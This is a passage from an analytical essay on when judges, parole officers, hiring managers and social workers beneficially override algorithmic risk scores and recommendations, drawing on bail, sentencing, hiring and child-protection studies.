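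*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) sets aside that last kind of disagreement. It studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

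Angelova and colleagues study judges who saw the algorithm's recommendation in every case, so the data can't show what effect the advice had. They instead compare the decisions judges made with the advice to those the algorithm would have made alone.

### Holding the release rate fixed

Let D = 1 mean detention and D = 0 release, and let Y(0) = 1 mean that the person would miss court or be arrested again if released. A judge's misconduct rate is

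M(judge) = Pr(Y(0) = 1 | the judge releases the person).

If she releases 80% of her defendants, the researchers compare her with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores, whatever cut-off that takes. The effect of her discretion is

M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate).

The difference is zero for a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does and only uses a different cutoff. A positive difference means that her ranking is worse than the algorithm's.

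Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 people, and 128 of them (16%) misbehave. Suppose also that the algorithm would release the 800 people with the lowest scores, of whom only 104 (13%) would misbehave. Both would jail 200 people, but the judge's choices lead to 24 more cases of misconduct and 24 more unnecessary detentions. The algorithm does better on both measures, so comparing the two doesn't require deciding how many unnecessary detentions are worth one new crime.

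### Estimating what detained people would have done

The algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues address this problem by using the court's close to random assignment of judges among people arrested at the same time and place. Because of this assignment, each judge's caseload contained about the same mix of risks.

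If one judge released everyone with a score at or below some cut-off, that group's misconduct rate would be the one the researchers need to evaluate the algorithm, and it would also apply to other judges' caseloads. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extend the line to a 100% release rate. This gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% if the court had released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, and 14.7% if it had released everyone.

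The method assumes that the line continues in the same direction beyond the data. Without any such assumption, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. The method does not require monotonicity across judges, which here would mean assuming that they are all equally good at predicting misconduct.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate and 10% did better. The 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same 90% figure. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5). When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, and used best and worst cases for everyone else, they still found at least 87% of judges did worse.

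They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery would have done. This is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% misbehaved. If the rate would have been 14.7% with everyone released, the people in jail would have misbehaved only about 9% of the time, less often than the people the judges let out. But an error of 1 point in the 14.7% becomes an error of about 6 points in the 9%, so the judges as a whole may have chosen no worse than at random. (Releasing everyone would lower the misconduct *rate*, but total misconduct would rise from about 132 to 147 cases per 1,000 arrests.)

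### The judges who beat the algorithm

The differences between judges are probably not due to luck, because a judge who did 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether the better judges had useful private information. They classed a judge as weaker if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and as better otherwise. For each group, they trained a model to predict whom the judges would release, using only information the algorithm also had. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges' decisions led to less defendant misconduct than the model of those decisions, while the weaker judges' decisions led to more than theirs. Whatever the judges used beyond the algorithm's inputs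 seems to have helped the better judges and hurt the weaker ones. Compared with the algorithm, the better group lowered the misconduct rate by 1.5 percentage points and the weaker group raised it by 3.5.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar kinds of defendants. They also didn't differ in experience, gender or political party, though former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. The weaker judges were harder on people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though these facts did little to predict their risk. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

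The most telling difference between the weaker and better judges was how they reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant before them. In the four shifts after hearing the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, misconduct among released defendants did not measurably fall after such a case, as it should have if the judges had learned something useful about risk.

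It is less clear that the better judges predicted misconduct more accurately. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If these measures prevent misconduct, a judge could achieve a lower misconduct rate than the algorithm while releasing the same people. That would still be a good reason to let her make the decisions, but it would not show that she was better at choosing whom to release.

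A court also couldn't easily let only the best 10% of judges override recommendations. That would be about six of the 62, and the researchers say their estimates are generally too imprecise to rate individual judges reliably.

### Overrides before an election

Judges' willingness to override also changes around elections. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang study bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the election, and misconduct rates changed little.

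When an election is near, a judge risks more political damage if she releases someone who then commits a crime, especially if an algorithm had recommended detention. The election gives her no new information about the defendant, so some overrides made when no election is near must also depend on how much political risk the judge is willing to take.

The small change in misconduct is weaker evidence, because even good advice might not have produced a visible drop. According to the appendix by Angelova and colleagues, the algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, and 17 of the 55 judges were up for re-election. If those 17 judges had detained an extra 10% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, or 2% of all defendants, and three in ten of these people would otherwise have misbehaved, total misconduct would have fallen by only 0.6 percentage points. A drop that small would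 be hard to detect with 17 judges.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia began using a risk score in sentencing to free up prison space after a 1994 law abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. The state aimed to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation or other lighter punishment. From July 2002, courts statewide scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If the score was below a cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended "alternative punishment".

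Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores changed sentences without a detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. To show that judges responded to the scores, they used regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The two groups are nearly alike, but only people below the cut-off get the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at that point is evidence that the recommendation caused it. The 2019 version reports that people just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up and got sentences about 23% longer.

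Judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for diversion. The jump is better evidence of the recommendation's influence than this rate, though it applies only to people near the cut-off. Some overrides were not the judge's own decision, since prosecutors and defence lawyers negotiated many of the sentences in plea deals.

To estimate the effect of adopting the score, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in outcomes for eligible offenders with the change for offenders the courts didn't score. Incarceration did not fall, but sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation for leniency as a reason to be harsher.

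In their appendix to the published version, Stevenson and Doleac estimate the change in new felony convictions within three years at +0.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to +1.9. A large reduction is therefore unlikely, even though moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should reduce crime, at least while the high-risk people are locked up.

### Why the score could be informative anyway

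The effect of adoption is E[Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0))], which depends on both how well a score predicts and how judges use it. Suppose a score correctly divides 1,000 offenders into two groups of 500, one with a 10% chance of reoffending if free and the other with a 30% chance, and the state has room to jail 500. If judges without the score jail people at random, the 500 left free commit 100 new offences (25 from the low-risk group and 75 from the high-risk group). Jailing the high-risk group instead would cut this to 50.

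Showing the score would have no effect, however, if judges could already recognize the high-risk group without it. It would also have no effect if they couldn't recognize the group but refused to use the score, perhaps because most of the high-risk people were young. The score is equally accurate in both cases, but following it could have prevented 50 offences only in the second.

Virginia's real score was much weaker than this one. In a random pair of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the reoffender had the higher score 58% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more data, and it reached only 59%. They think this is partly because the offenders were so similar to one another. A weak score limits the possible gains, but this one was still better than chance.

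In their 2019 version, they also used the jump at the cut-off as an instrument to test whether prison might make people more likely to reoffend, which could cancel out the benefit of locking up the riskiest people. They found that incarceration reduced new offences over periods of up to seven years.

### Leniency toward the young

Judges did depart from the score in a consistent way, by going easier on young defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's risk score, while five or more adult stays in prison or jail added 9. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame for their actions. The published appendix implies that defendants under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than those of older defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge.

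This leniency reduced the new system's effect on young defendants. In the 2019 version, adoption raised the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 percentage points.

The simulations for the published version show a trade-off. Strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people. How much less depends on what counts as following the advice, since a recommendation for "alternative punishment" doesn't specify a sentence. Stevenson and Doleac tried four variants in their appendix:

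| Sentences under strict adherence | Change in incarceration rate | Change for under-23s relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison for anyone rated low risk | −19 points | +12 points |
| As above, but 12 months in jail if the guidelines recommended prison | −7 points | +8 points |
| As in the second row, with average sentences for high-risk people | +5 points | +11 points |
| As in the first row, with average sentences for high-risk people | −7 points | +16 points |

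"Average" here means the average sentence that judges gave people with the same score and guideline sentence. Young people fare worse in every row, and one row shows no overall reduction in incarceration. Someone who thinks a 20-year-old is less to blame than a 35-year-old could reasonably prefer the judges' overrides, even knowing that the 20-year-old is more likely to reoffend.

### Parole officers in Georgia

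Overrides in parole look more successful at first. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored them from 1 to 10 and recommended standard, high or specialized supervision, which parole officers could override. Among 8,352 people with scores next to a cut-off, officers chose stricter supervision than recommended for 1,254 and lighter supervision for 941.

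After a stricter override, 55% of people were arrested again within three years, compared with 62% when the officer followed the recommendation. Different adjustments for recorded characteristics gave differences of 5 to 8 percentage points. Lighter supervision had no significant association with new arrests. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers' discretion can reduce reoffending and save resources.

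The researchers say that parolees were randomly assigned to officers, but their main regression compares parolees who got overrides with those who didn't, so it has the same selection problem as other comparisons of followed and overridden advice. A stronger test would compare the caseloads of officers who override often with those of officers who rarely do.

Assamidanov and Powell argue that selection makes their estimate too conservative, because officers presumably choose stricter supervision for more dangerous people, but their data don't clearly support this. People whose officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended had more past arrests for violence (1.3 on average, against 0.9 for those whose officers followed the algorithm). But they were also older and had fewer past arrests for drugs, property crime and felonies overall. Officers may have been worried about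 rare violent crimes, while the study counts any new arrest, including for minor offences. On that measure, the group could have been less risky to begin with.

Even a perfect estimate would not show that officers had useful private information. A stricter override means closer supervision, which might reduce arrests just as much among people the officers didn't pick. To show that officers choose well, a study would have to find that closer supervision helps the people they pick more than it would help others with the same score.

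*Risk Assessment Overrides: Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction* studies officers who change the risk levels that a tool assigns, and reaches a less favourable conclusion. Both studies could be right. When an officer moves someone into a higher risk category, the extra supervision may keep that person out of trouble, which would make the override look like a bad prediction.

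### The conflict with Dane County

The mid-Atlantic results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge imposed unnecessary bail less often than the assessment would have. One difference is that they tested the assessment at its own cut-off, which was stricter than the judge's, so the judge could look better by being more lenient without being any better at judging risk.

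Suppose 300 of 1,000 people would be arrested again if released. A tool recommends cash bail for 360 people, of whom 130 would be arrested again. Following it would impose unnecessary bail on 230 people and release 170 by mistake. A judge who ignores the tool and picks 250 people at random would impose unnecessary bail on about 175 and release about 225 by mistake. Both methods make about 400 errors, so anyone who considers unnecessary bail even slightly worse than a mistaken release should prefer random selection. But if the tool recommended bail for only the 250 people with the highest risk scores, it should identify at least 90 of those who would be arrested again, compared with about 75 for random selection.

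Nothing suggests that the Dane County judge was guessing. But the published comparison doesn't show how the assessment would have performed at his own release rate. If both studies made that comparison, their results could well agree.

Their findings might also differ because the tools and judges differed. The mid-Atlantic city had built its tool from local data and updated it several times, while the assessment may have predicted poorly in Dane County. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing began, so they had less private information than the Dane County judge did. That trial also involved essentially only one judge, who might have been among the best 10% of judges anywhere.

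The two studies also define decisions and outcomes differently. Angelova and colleagues count someone who pays bail and goes home as released, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues count requiring cash bail as the strict decision, even if the person pays. Angelova and colleagues also combine missed hearings with new arrests in their main measure, while Ben-Michael and colleagues treat them separately.

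### Aims that the outcome leaves out

The mid-Atlantic judges may have been pursuing aims other than preventing misconduct, as judges in Virginia did when they were lenient with young defendants. A judge might release a mother despite a high risk of misconduct because her children would otherwise go into care. The judge would then do worse than the algorithm at preventing misconduct, even if the judge predicted it perfectly.

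The reply that judges may have other goals is weaker for bail than for sentencing. A sentence can reflect blame and the hope of reform, but the city's bail judges are allowed to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests. Angelova and colleagues also tested several versions of this reply. If judges cared mainly about serious crime, they should do better when more harmful offences are given more weight, but 91% still did worse than the algorithm. If judges were deliberately lenient toward a group such as the young, the gap between them and the algorithm should shrink when the researchers compare people within that group. But at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every subgroup by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge.

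These tests can't rule out that judges have aims that depend on facts outside the data, like the mother's children. But such aims would not explain why the weaker judges jailed more people after hearing about a stranger's violent crime.

An override doesn't deserve respect just because it follows a consistent aim. In Stevenson and Doleac's appendix, the comparison that shows leniency toward young defendants also implies that Black defendants in Virginia got sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge.

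Judges may also be protecting themselves from blame. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Yet after its adoption, the incarceration rate for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made leniency easier to defend if the person offended again. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, similarly attributes the effect of lenient bail recommendations to a change in the consequences judges face for certain decisions. Before the score, judges may therefore have imposed some harsh sentences because they feared a backlash, even when they privately thought the risk was low.

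## Managers' overrides of hiring tests

A good override is easier to define in hiring than in sentencing because employers can decide what their hiring managers should aim for. A call centre that loses most of its staff within months, for example, wants employees who will stay. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) asked whether managers who override a job test are better at finding people who will stay.

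The study covers 15 firms that hire for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name the job but compare it to data entry, call-centre work and marking standardized tests. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, although the firms had typically paid for several weeks of training. The job test is an online questionnaire about computer skills, personality, reasoning and situations that arise at work. An algorithm turns the answers into a score of green (48% of applicants), yellow (32%) or red (20%). The firms encouraged managers to use the scores but let them hire whomever they preferred. The data cover about 266,000 hires, 91,000 of them after testing began.

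### Tenure after the test arrived

Because the firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, Hoffman and colleagues could compare the change in tenure at a location that had just adopted it with the change over the same months at locations that had not. After adjusting for local unemployment and each location's trend, they found that hires stayed just over 25% longer once the test was in use (95% interval roughly 11% to 43%). NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, which summarizes an earlier version of the paper, gives about 15%. In the final version, the increase is about 14% if the analysis includes only workers who had already left.

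Tenure had not been rising faster at the locations that adopted the test early, so firms do not appear to have introduced it first where retention was already improving. The company that sells the test said the timing depended on factors such as geography and which managers were free to oversee it.

Managers could still ignore the scores, so this is the effect of showing them the scores, including the effect of any bad overrides. We can't tell from it how long hires would have stayed if the firms had hired strictly by score. Some of the gain may not come from better choices by managers, because the questionnaire takes 30 to 60 minutes and may have put off applicants who weren't serious about the job.

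### The exception rate

An exception occurs when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired. Hoffman and colleagues count every such pair among the applicants whom one manager considered at one location in one month. They then divide by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made:

exception rate = [yellows hired × greens unhired + reds hired × (greens unhired + yellows unhired)] ÷ maximum.

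Suppose a manager has two jobs to fill and ten applicants, of whom four are green, four yellow and two red. She would make the most exceptions by hiring both reds. Each red hire would count as eight exceptions, one for each green or yellow applicant passed over, for a total of 16.

| Applicants hired | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two greens | 0 | 0% |
| One green, one yellow | 1 × 3 = 3 | 19% |
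| One green, one red | 1 × (3 + 4) = 7 | 44% |
| Two yellows | 2 × 4 = 8 | 50% |
| Two reds | 2 × (4 + 4) = 16 | 100% |

Choosing two applicants at random from this pool would give an average exception rate of 36%. The average across the real pools was 22%. Like an acceptance rate, the exception rate measures agreement with the test, not the test's influence.

### What should happen if managers know more

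In Hoffman and colleagues' model, the value a manager places on hiring someone is

U = (1 − k)a + kb,

where a is the person's value to the firm, b is anything else that appeals to the manager, and k is the manager's bias, from 0 to 1. The second term covers honest mistakes as well as favouritism. For example, b could be a shared hobby, or a confident manner that the manager wrongly takes as a sign of reliability. The manager can't observe a directly but learns something about it from the résumé and interview, in addition to the test score.

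Managers make more exceptions when they have better private information or when they are more biased. An unbiased manager hires a yellow over a green only when her private information leads her to expect that the yellow will be the better worker. If all managers were unbiased, those who made more exceptions would be better informed, and their hires should be better on average. If their hires are worse, private information can't fully explain the exceptions.

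Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, hires' tenure was about 6% shorter. This estimate compares managers at the same location and adjusts for the month, the type of position, local unemployment, the number of applicants, the share hired and the mix of scores. It is imprecise, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 11%. Hoffman and colleagues calculate that tenure would be about 15% longer at a firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions than at one whose managers were all at the 90th.

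The test also helped less at locations where managers later made more exceptions. Tenure rose by 0.23 log points at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 0.09 at a location one standard deviation above the average.

### Objections to the comparison

Applicants were not randomly assigned to managers, whereas the mid-Atlantic court assigned defendants to judges almost at random. A manager who recruits for an unpopular night shift might lose her green applicants to other employers, hire yellow ones instead and then see them leave early. Her exception rate would be high and her hires' tenure short, even if all her choices were sensible. Comparing managers at the same location removes only some of these differences in circumstances.

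The data also don't include job offers. If all the green applicants turned the job down, hiring a yellow applicant would still count as an exception. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and got similar results.

Tenure may be too narrow a measure of a good hire. The test was designed largely to predict how long people stay, so judging managers by tenure favours the test. There is little sign in the data that managers accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. Among about 29,000 workers with records of output per hour, those hired by managers who made more exceptions were no more productive, and the estimate rules out all but a tiny gain. These records cover only some of the firms, and only workers who had finished training. Managers also had targets for filling jobs by a certain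 date, according to the company that sells the test. A manager might reasonably prefer a yellow applicant who could start by that date to a green applicant who couldn't.

The most basic difficulty is that nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, which is called the selective labels problem. Hoffman and colleagues partly address it by studying greens whom a manager passed over one month but who got a job there later. These greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them from the same pool, a difference that could easily be chance. (The gap was 8% in an early version that Carrier Management (2015) reported.) The evidence against hiring reds is stronger. Greens passed over in favour of a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows about 12% longer.

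But passed-over applicants who later got a job may not be typical of those who never did. Someone at the firm eventually chose them, and they still wanted the job weeks or months later. Both facts could make them more likely to stay. Hoffman and colleagues found that a longer wait did not predict a better or worse worker, but that check also includes only people the firms hired.

### Why banning overrides might not help

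Even if high exception rates do reflect bias, banning exceptions could make hiring worse. Suppose hires stay 100 days on average when managers go strictly by the scores. One manager has an exception rate of 10% and uses her private information well, and her hires stay 115 days. Another knows just as much about applicants but also favours people who share his hobbies. His exception rate is 40%, and his hires still stay 105 days.

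As in the real data, the manager who makes more exceptions has worse hires. Extending a straight line through the two managers' results to zero exceptions would give 118 days. But banning exceptions would reduce both managers' results to 100 days, because it would also block the good exceptions. The firm would do better to leave the first manager alone and persuade the second to make fewer exceptions.

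Hoffman and colleagues' model allows for this possibility, and they cite later theoretical work by Alexander Frankel showing that a firm may do best by capping the number of exceptions. In an interview for Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, Hoffman says that the link between exceptions and short tenure did not hold for every manager, and that the findings don't mean algorithms should replace human decisions entirely.

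Of the two main results, the 25% increase estimates what the firms gained by giving managers the test while leaving them free to override it. The 6% difference suggests that some managers use that freedom badly, but it doesn't show which overrides were mistakes or how much a firm would gain by forbidding overrides.

### Interviewing applicants whom screeners rejected

An employer can find out whether its rejections were mistakes by giving some of the rejected applicants a chance. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment in which a large company did this with applicants for software engineering jobs. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of past applications to predict who would get an offer. About 40,000 new people applied, and the algorithm gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer.

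A virtual coin flip sent half of these 800 candidates straight to an interview. The other half went to the company's usual screeners, who read the résumés without knowing what the algorithm had predicted. The interviewers didn't know how any candidate had been chosen.

About 50% of the applicants who went to the screeners got an interview, compared with about 80% of those whom the coin flip favoured. Most of the rest had withdrawn. For every 100 applicants, the coin flip therefore added about 30 interviews, all with people whom the screeners would have rejected. It also added about 11 people who passed and got an offer. Dividing 11 by 30 gives a pass rate of 37%. If R = 1 is a recommendation to interview, D = 1 is an interview and Y = 1 is a pass,

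E[Y(1) | R = 1, D(0) = 0] = 37%.

A trial that varies only whether decision-makers see the advice can't provide this figure for everyone they would turn down, such as the 300 untreated patients in the hospital example. Here, the company followed the recommendation regardless of what its screeners thought.

The screeners were right that most of the applicants they rejected and the algorithm approved would fail the interview. But these applicants were still 14% more likely to pass than those whom both approved, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they also wrote more code. A screener can therefore be right about most rejections and still give interviews to weaker candidates.

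The experiment tests only disagreements in which the algorithm recommends an applicant and the screener rejects them. Applicants whom the algorithm scored below 10% were interviewed as usual if a screener liked them, but Cowgill's 2020 draft leaves blank the comparison with applicants whom only the screeners chose. The results also come from one company and from the 2% of applicants the algorithm rated highest.

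The screeners had not seen the algorithm's advice when they made these rejections, so the rejections were unaided decisions rather than overrides. In a separate test, the company told screeners which applicants the algorithm had recommended from the group already getting interviews, and asked whether they agreed. They agreed in 85% of cases, compared with 60% when they judged applicants without this information. If nobody reacted against the advice, it caused 25 ÷ 85, or about 29%, of the agreement, compared with about 7% in Dane County. But the screeners' answers did not affect who got an interview, so they may have deferred more readily than they would in a real decision.

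The screeners' own ratings of these applicants helped predict who would pass, but not once Cowgill controlled for the algorithm's score. This is not very surprising, because the screeners and the algorithm used the same résumés. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study could interview applicants, which gave them more opportunity to learn something the test had missed.

### AI interviewers

Companies now also use AI to conduct interviews. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested the value of the resulting reports on 1,108 applicants for technical jobs who had all completed an AI interview. They randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw only the résumé and a score based on it, or to one who also saw the AI's report on the applicant's skills. Recruiters could shortlist anyone they liked. A hiring manager who had not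 seen the report then interviewed the finalists.

Of the finalists whose recruiters saw the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. Because there were only 140 finalists, the margin of error is about 17 points either way, almost as large as the difference. Each recruiter either had the reports throughout or never had them, so part of the gap could reflect differences between recruiters. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that runs the AI interviews.

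The report seems to have led recruiters to choose people with weaker résumé scores but stronger skills in the AI interview. Like the 25% gain from the job test, this result measures the effect of showing information to people who are free to ignore it. It can't show whether recruiters gained or lost by departing from the report.

Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) quotes results from an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel. A recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. With AI interviews, 12% more applicants got offers, 18% more started work and 17% more were still in the job after 30 days. Starts and retention rose by almost the same proportion, so people who started work after an AI interview were probably about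 as likely to stay as the others. There was no obvious loss of quality in the first month. But the AI only conducted the interviews, so recruiters had no hiring recommendation to override.

Company records are harder to interpret when recruiters can ignore an AI's recommendations. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters can skip the AI's list of candidates and search the database themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that they decide whether to use the list job by job, often based on how difficult the job seems. Comparing searches with and without the list would therefore partly compare easy jobs with hard ones.

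Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tracked applicants for technology jobs, including those the original employer had turned down. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately scored the same recorded interviews, and the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was.

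That still isn't the same as predicting who would have done well in the original job. Most Fortune 100 companies use the tool, so some applicants may have found work elsewhere partly because another employer also used it. The recruiters didn't see the AI's scores, so the study compares two independent judgements and doesn't show what recruiters would add by overriding the tool.

Overrides matter most when the tool is bad, but people may not make them even then. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen résumés with simulated AI systems that favoured candidates of some races. Participants could reject the recommendations but usually didn't, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of 181 professional recruiters, argues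 that people have less reason to pay attention as an AI improves. A recruiter who stops reading résumés closely has little private information to help correct the AI when it is wrong.

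## How advice changes decisions without being followed

A recommendation can influence someone who doesn't follow it. A social worker who sees a high risk score may read the family's file more closely and still decide against a visit. A doctor may reject the suggested treatment but choose one close to it. Both cases count as overrides in records that show only whether people followed the advice. Such records can also make it look as if people learned more from the advice than they did. A judge may learn nothing new from a recommendation but follow it because she expects to be blamed for ignoring it.

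### A child-protection trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which giving social workers a risk score seems to have protected children, even though the workers didn't investigate high-scoring children any more often. The trial took place in a Colorado county where teams of about five workers meet each weekday to discuss reports of suspected abuse or neglect. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases.

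The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the predicted chance that the county will place a child in foster care within two years. It is based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, which workers could already look up, and does not use the new report. The tool makes no explicit recommendation, but workers can read a high score as advice to investigate.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Grimon and Mills randomized access to the tool by household, and families who were reported again kept their assignment. Teams could ignore the tool, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

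Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. (An earlier version of the paper gave 29%.) This drop was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just significant (p = 0.046). All six components fell. The researchers had registered the components in advance, but not the index. The trial is reasonable evidence of a benefit, but it would not be very surprising if the result were due to chance.

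Access to the score seems to have changed which children the teams chose to investigate. It did not raise the total number of investigations or the share of high-scoring children investigated. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, which suggests that the teams overlooked fewer children in danger, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the teams had the score, compared with 6% when the teams did not, although the investigators themselves didn't normally know the score.

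Suppose 100 children have the top score and 20 of them are in serious danger. Teams investigate 30 of the 100 whether or not they see the score.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated, in danger | 6 | 12 |
| Investigated, not in danger | 24 | 18 |
| Agreement with advice to investigate | 30% | 30% |

The teams found twice as many children in danger, but agreement didn't change. The score led them to investigate at least six more children in danger and to leave out at least six others they would otherwise have investigated. The second group are contrarian cases, so monotonicity fails. An analyst who estimated the number of compliers from the rise in agreement would get zero, and the complier ratio would require dividing by zero. Exclusion could still hold, because the children's outcomes may have changed only through the decision to investigate. Grimon and Mills found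 no overall increase in other services that might have helped the children instead.

### What the teams talked about

Notes from the meetings give some evidence of how the score helped. Teams that could see it were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which let them concentrate on whether something had recently changed.

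Harm fell mainly in cases where the notes expressed uncertainty, as we would expect if the score helped teams think through difficult reports. But the changes in wording are small, and the researchers chose the word groups themselves. A team might also write "prior" more often because it has just looked at a summary of the family's past. We can't rule out from this trial that any display drawing attention to family history would have worked as well, whatever number it showed.

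Whether the county should let the score decide depends partly on what the workers contribute. The trial had no arm in which the score alone decided, partly because state law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead used the outcomes of children in the hidden arm to estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

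| Decision without the score | AI-alone would investigate | AI-alone would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the observed outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without an investigation |
| Team did not investigate | Try a range of possible benefits from an investigation | Use the observed outcome |

The assumption in the top right cell favours AI-alone, since it means cancelling the team's investigation does no harm. Even so, estimated harm was higher under AI-alone than when teams had the score, unless an investigation reduced a child's harm index by more than about one standard deviation. That would be a very large effect, because children who went into foster care differed from other children by only about half that much.

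However, the difference between AI-alone and the assisted teams is not statistically significant. AI-alone could also do better than the calculation suggests, because some investigations may hurt families, and cancelling those would help. AI-alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without the score, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm for those groups. These results are for a tool that ignores the current allegation, and a system that could read the caller's report might do much better on its own.

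### Northampton County

In a Northampton County trial, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomized access to a risk score for 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors used the score to decide which child-protection cases needed closer scrutiny. With the score, the county placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little, a pattern that Grimon and Mills did not find. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

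In this trial, an increase in agreement with the score would have revealed at least some of its influence. The contrast may be because workers saw the score at different stages. In Colorado, they had to weigh it against a new allegation, which often determined whether an investigation was legally possible. In Northampton, the cases had already reached investigation, where a history of serious trouble may be a better guide to which families need more help.

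The two trials also measured benefits differently. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in repeat reports, which they consider a noisy measure because it depends on who sees the child and decides to call. Foster care changes who sees a child, which might partly explain the drop in reports in Northampton.

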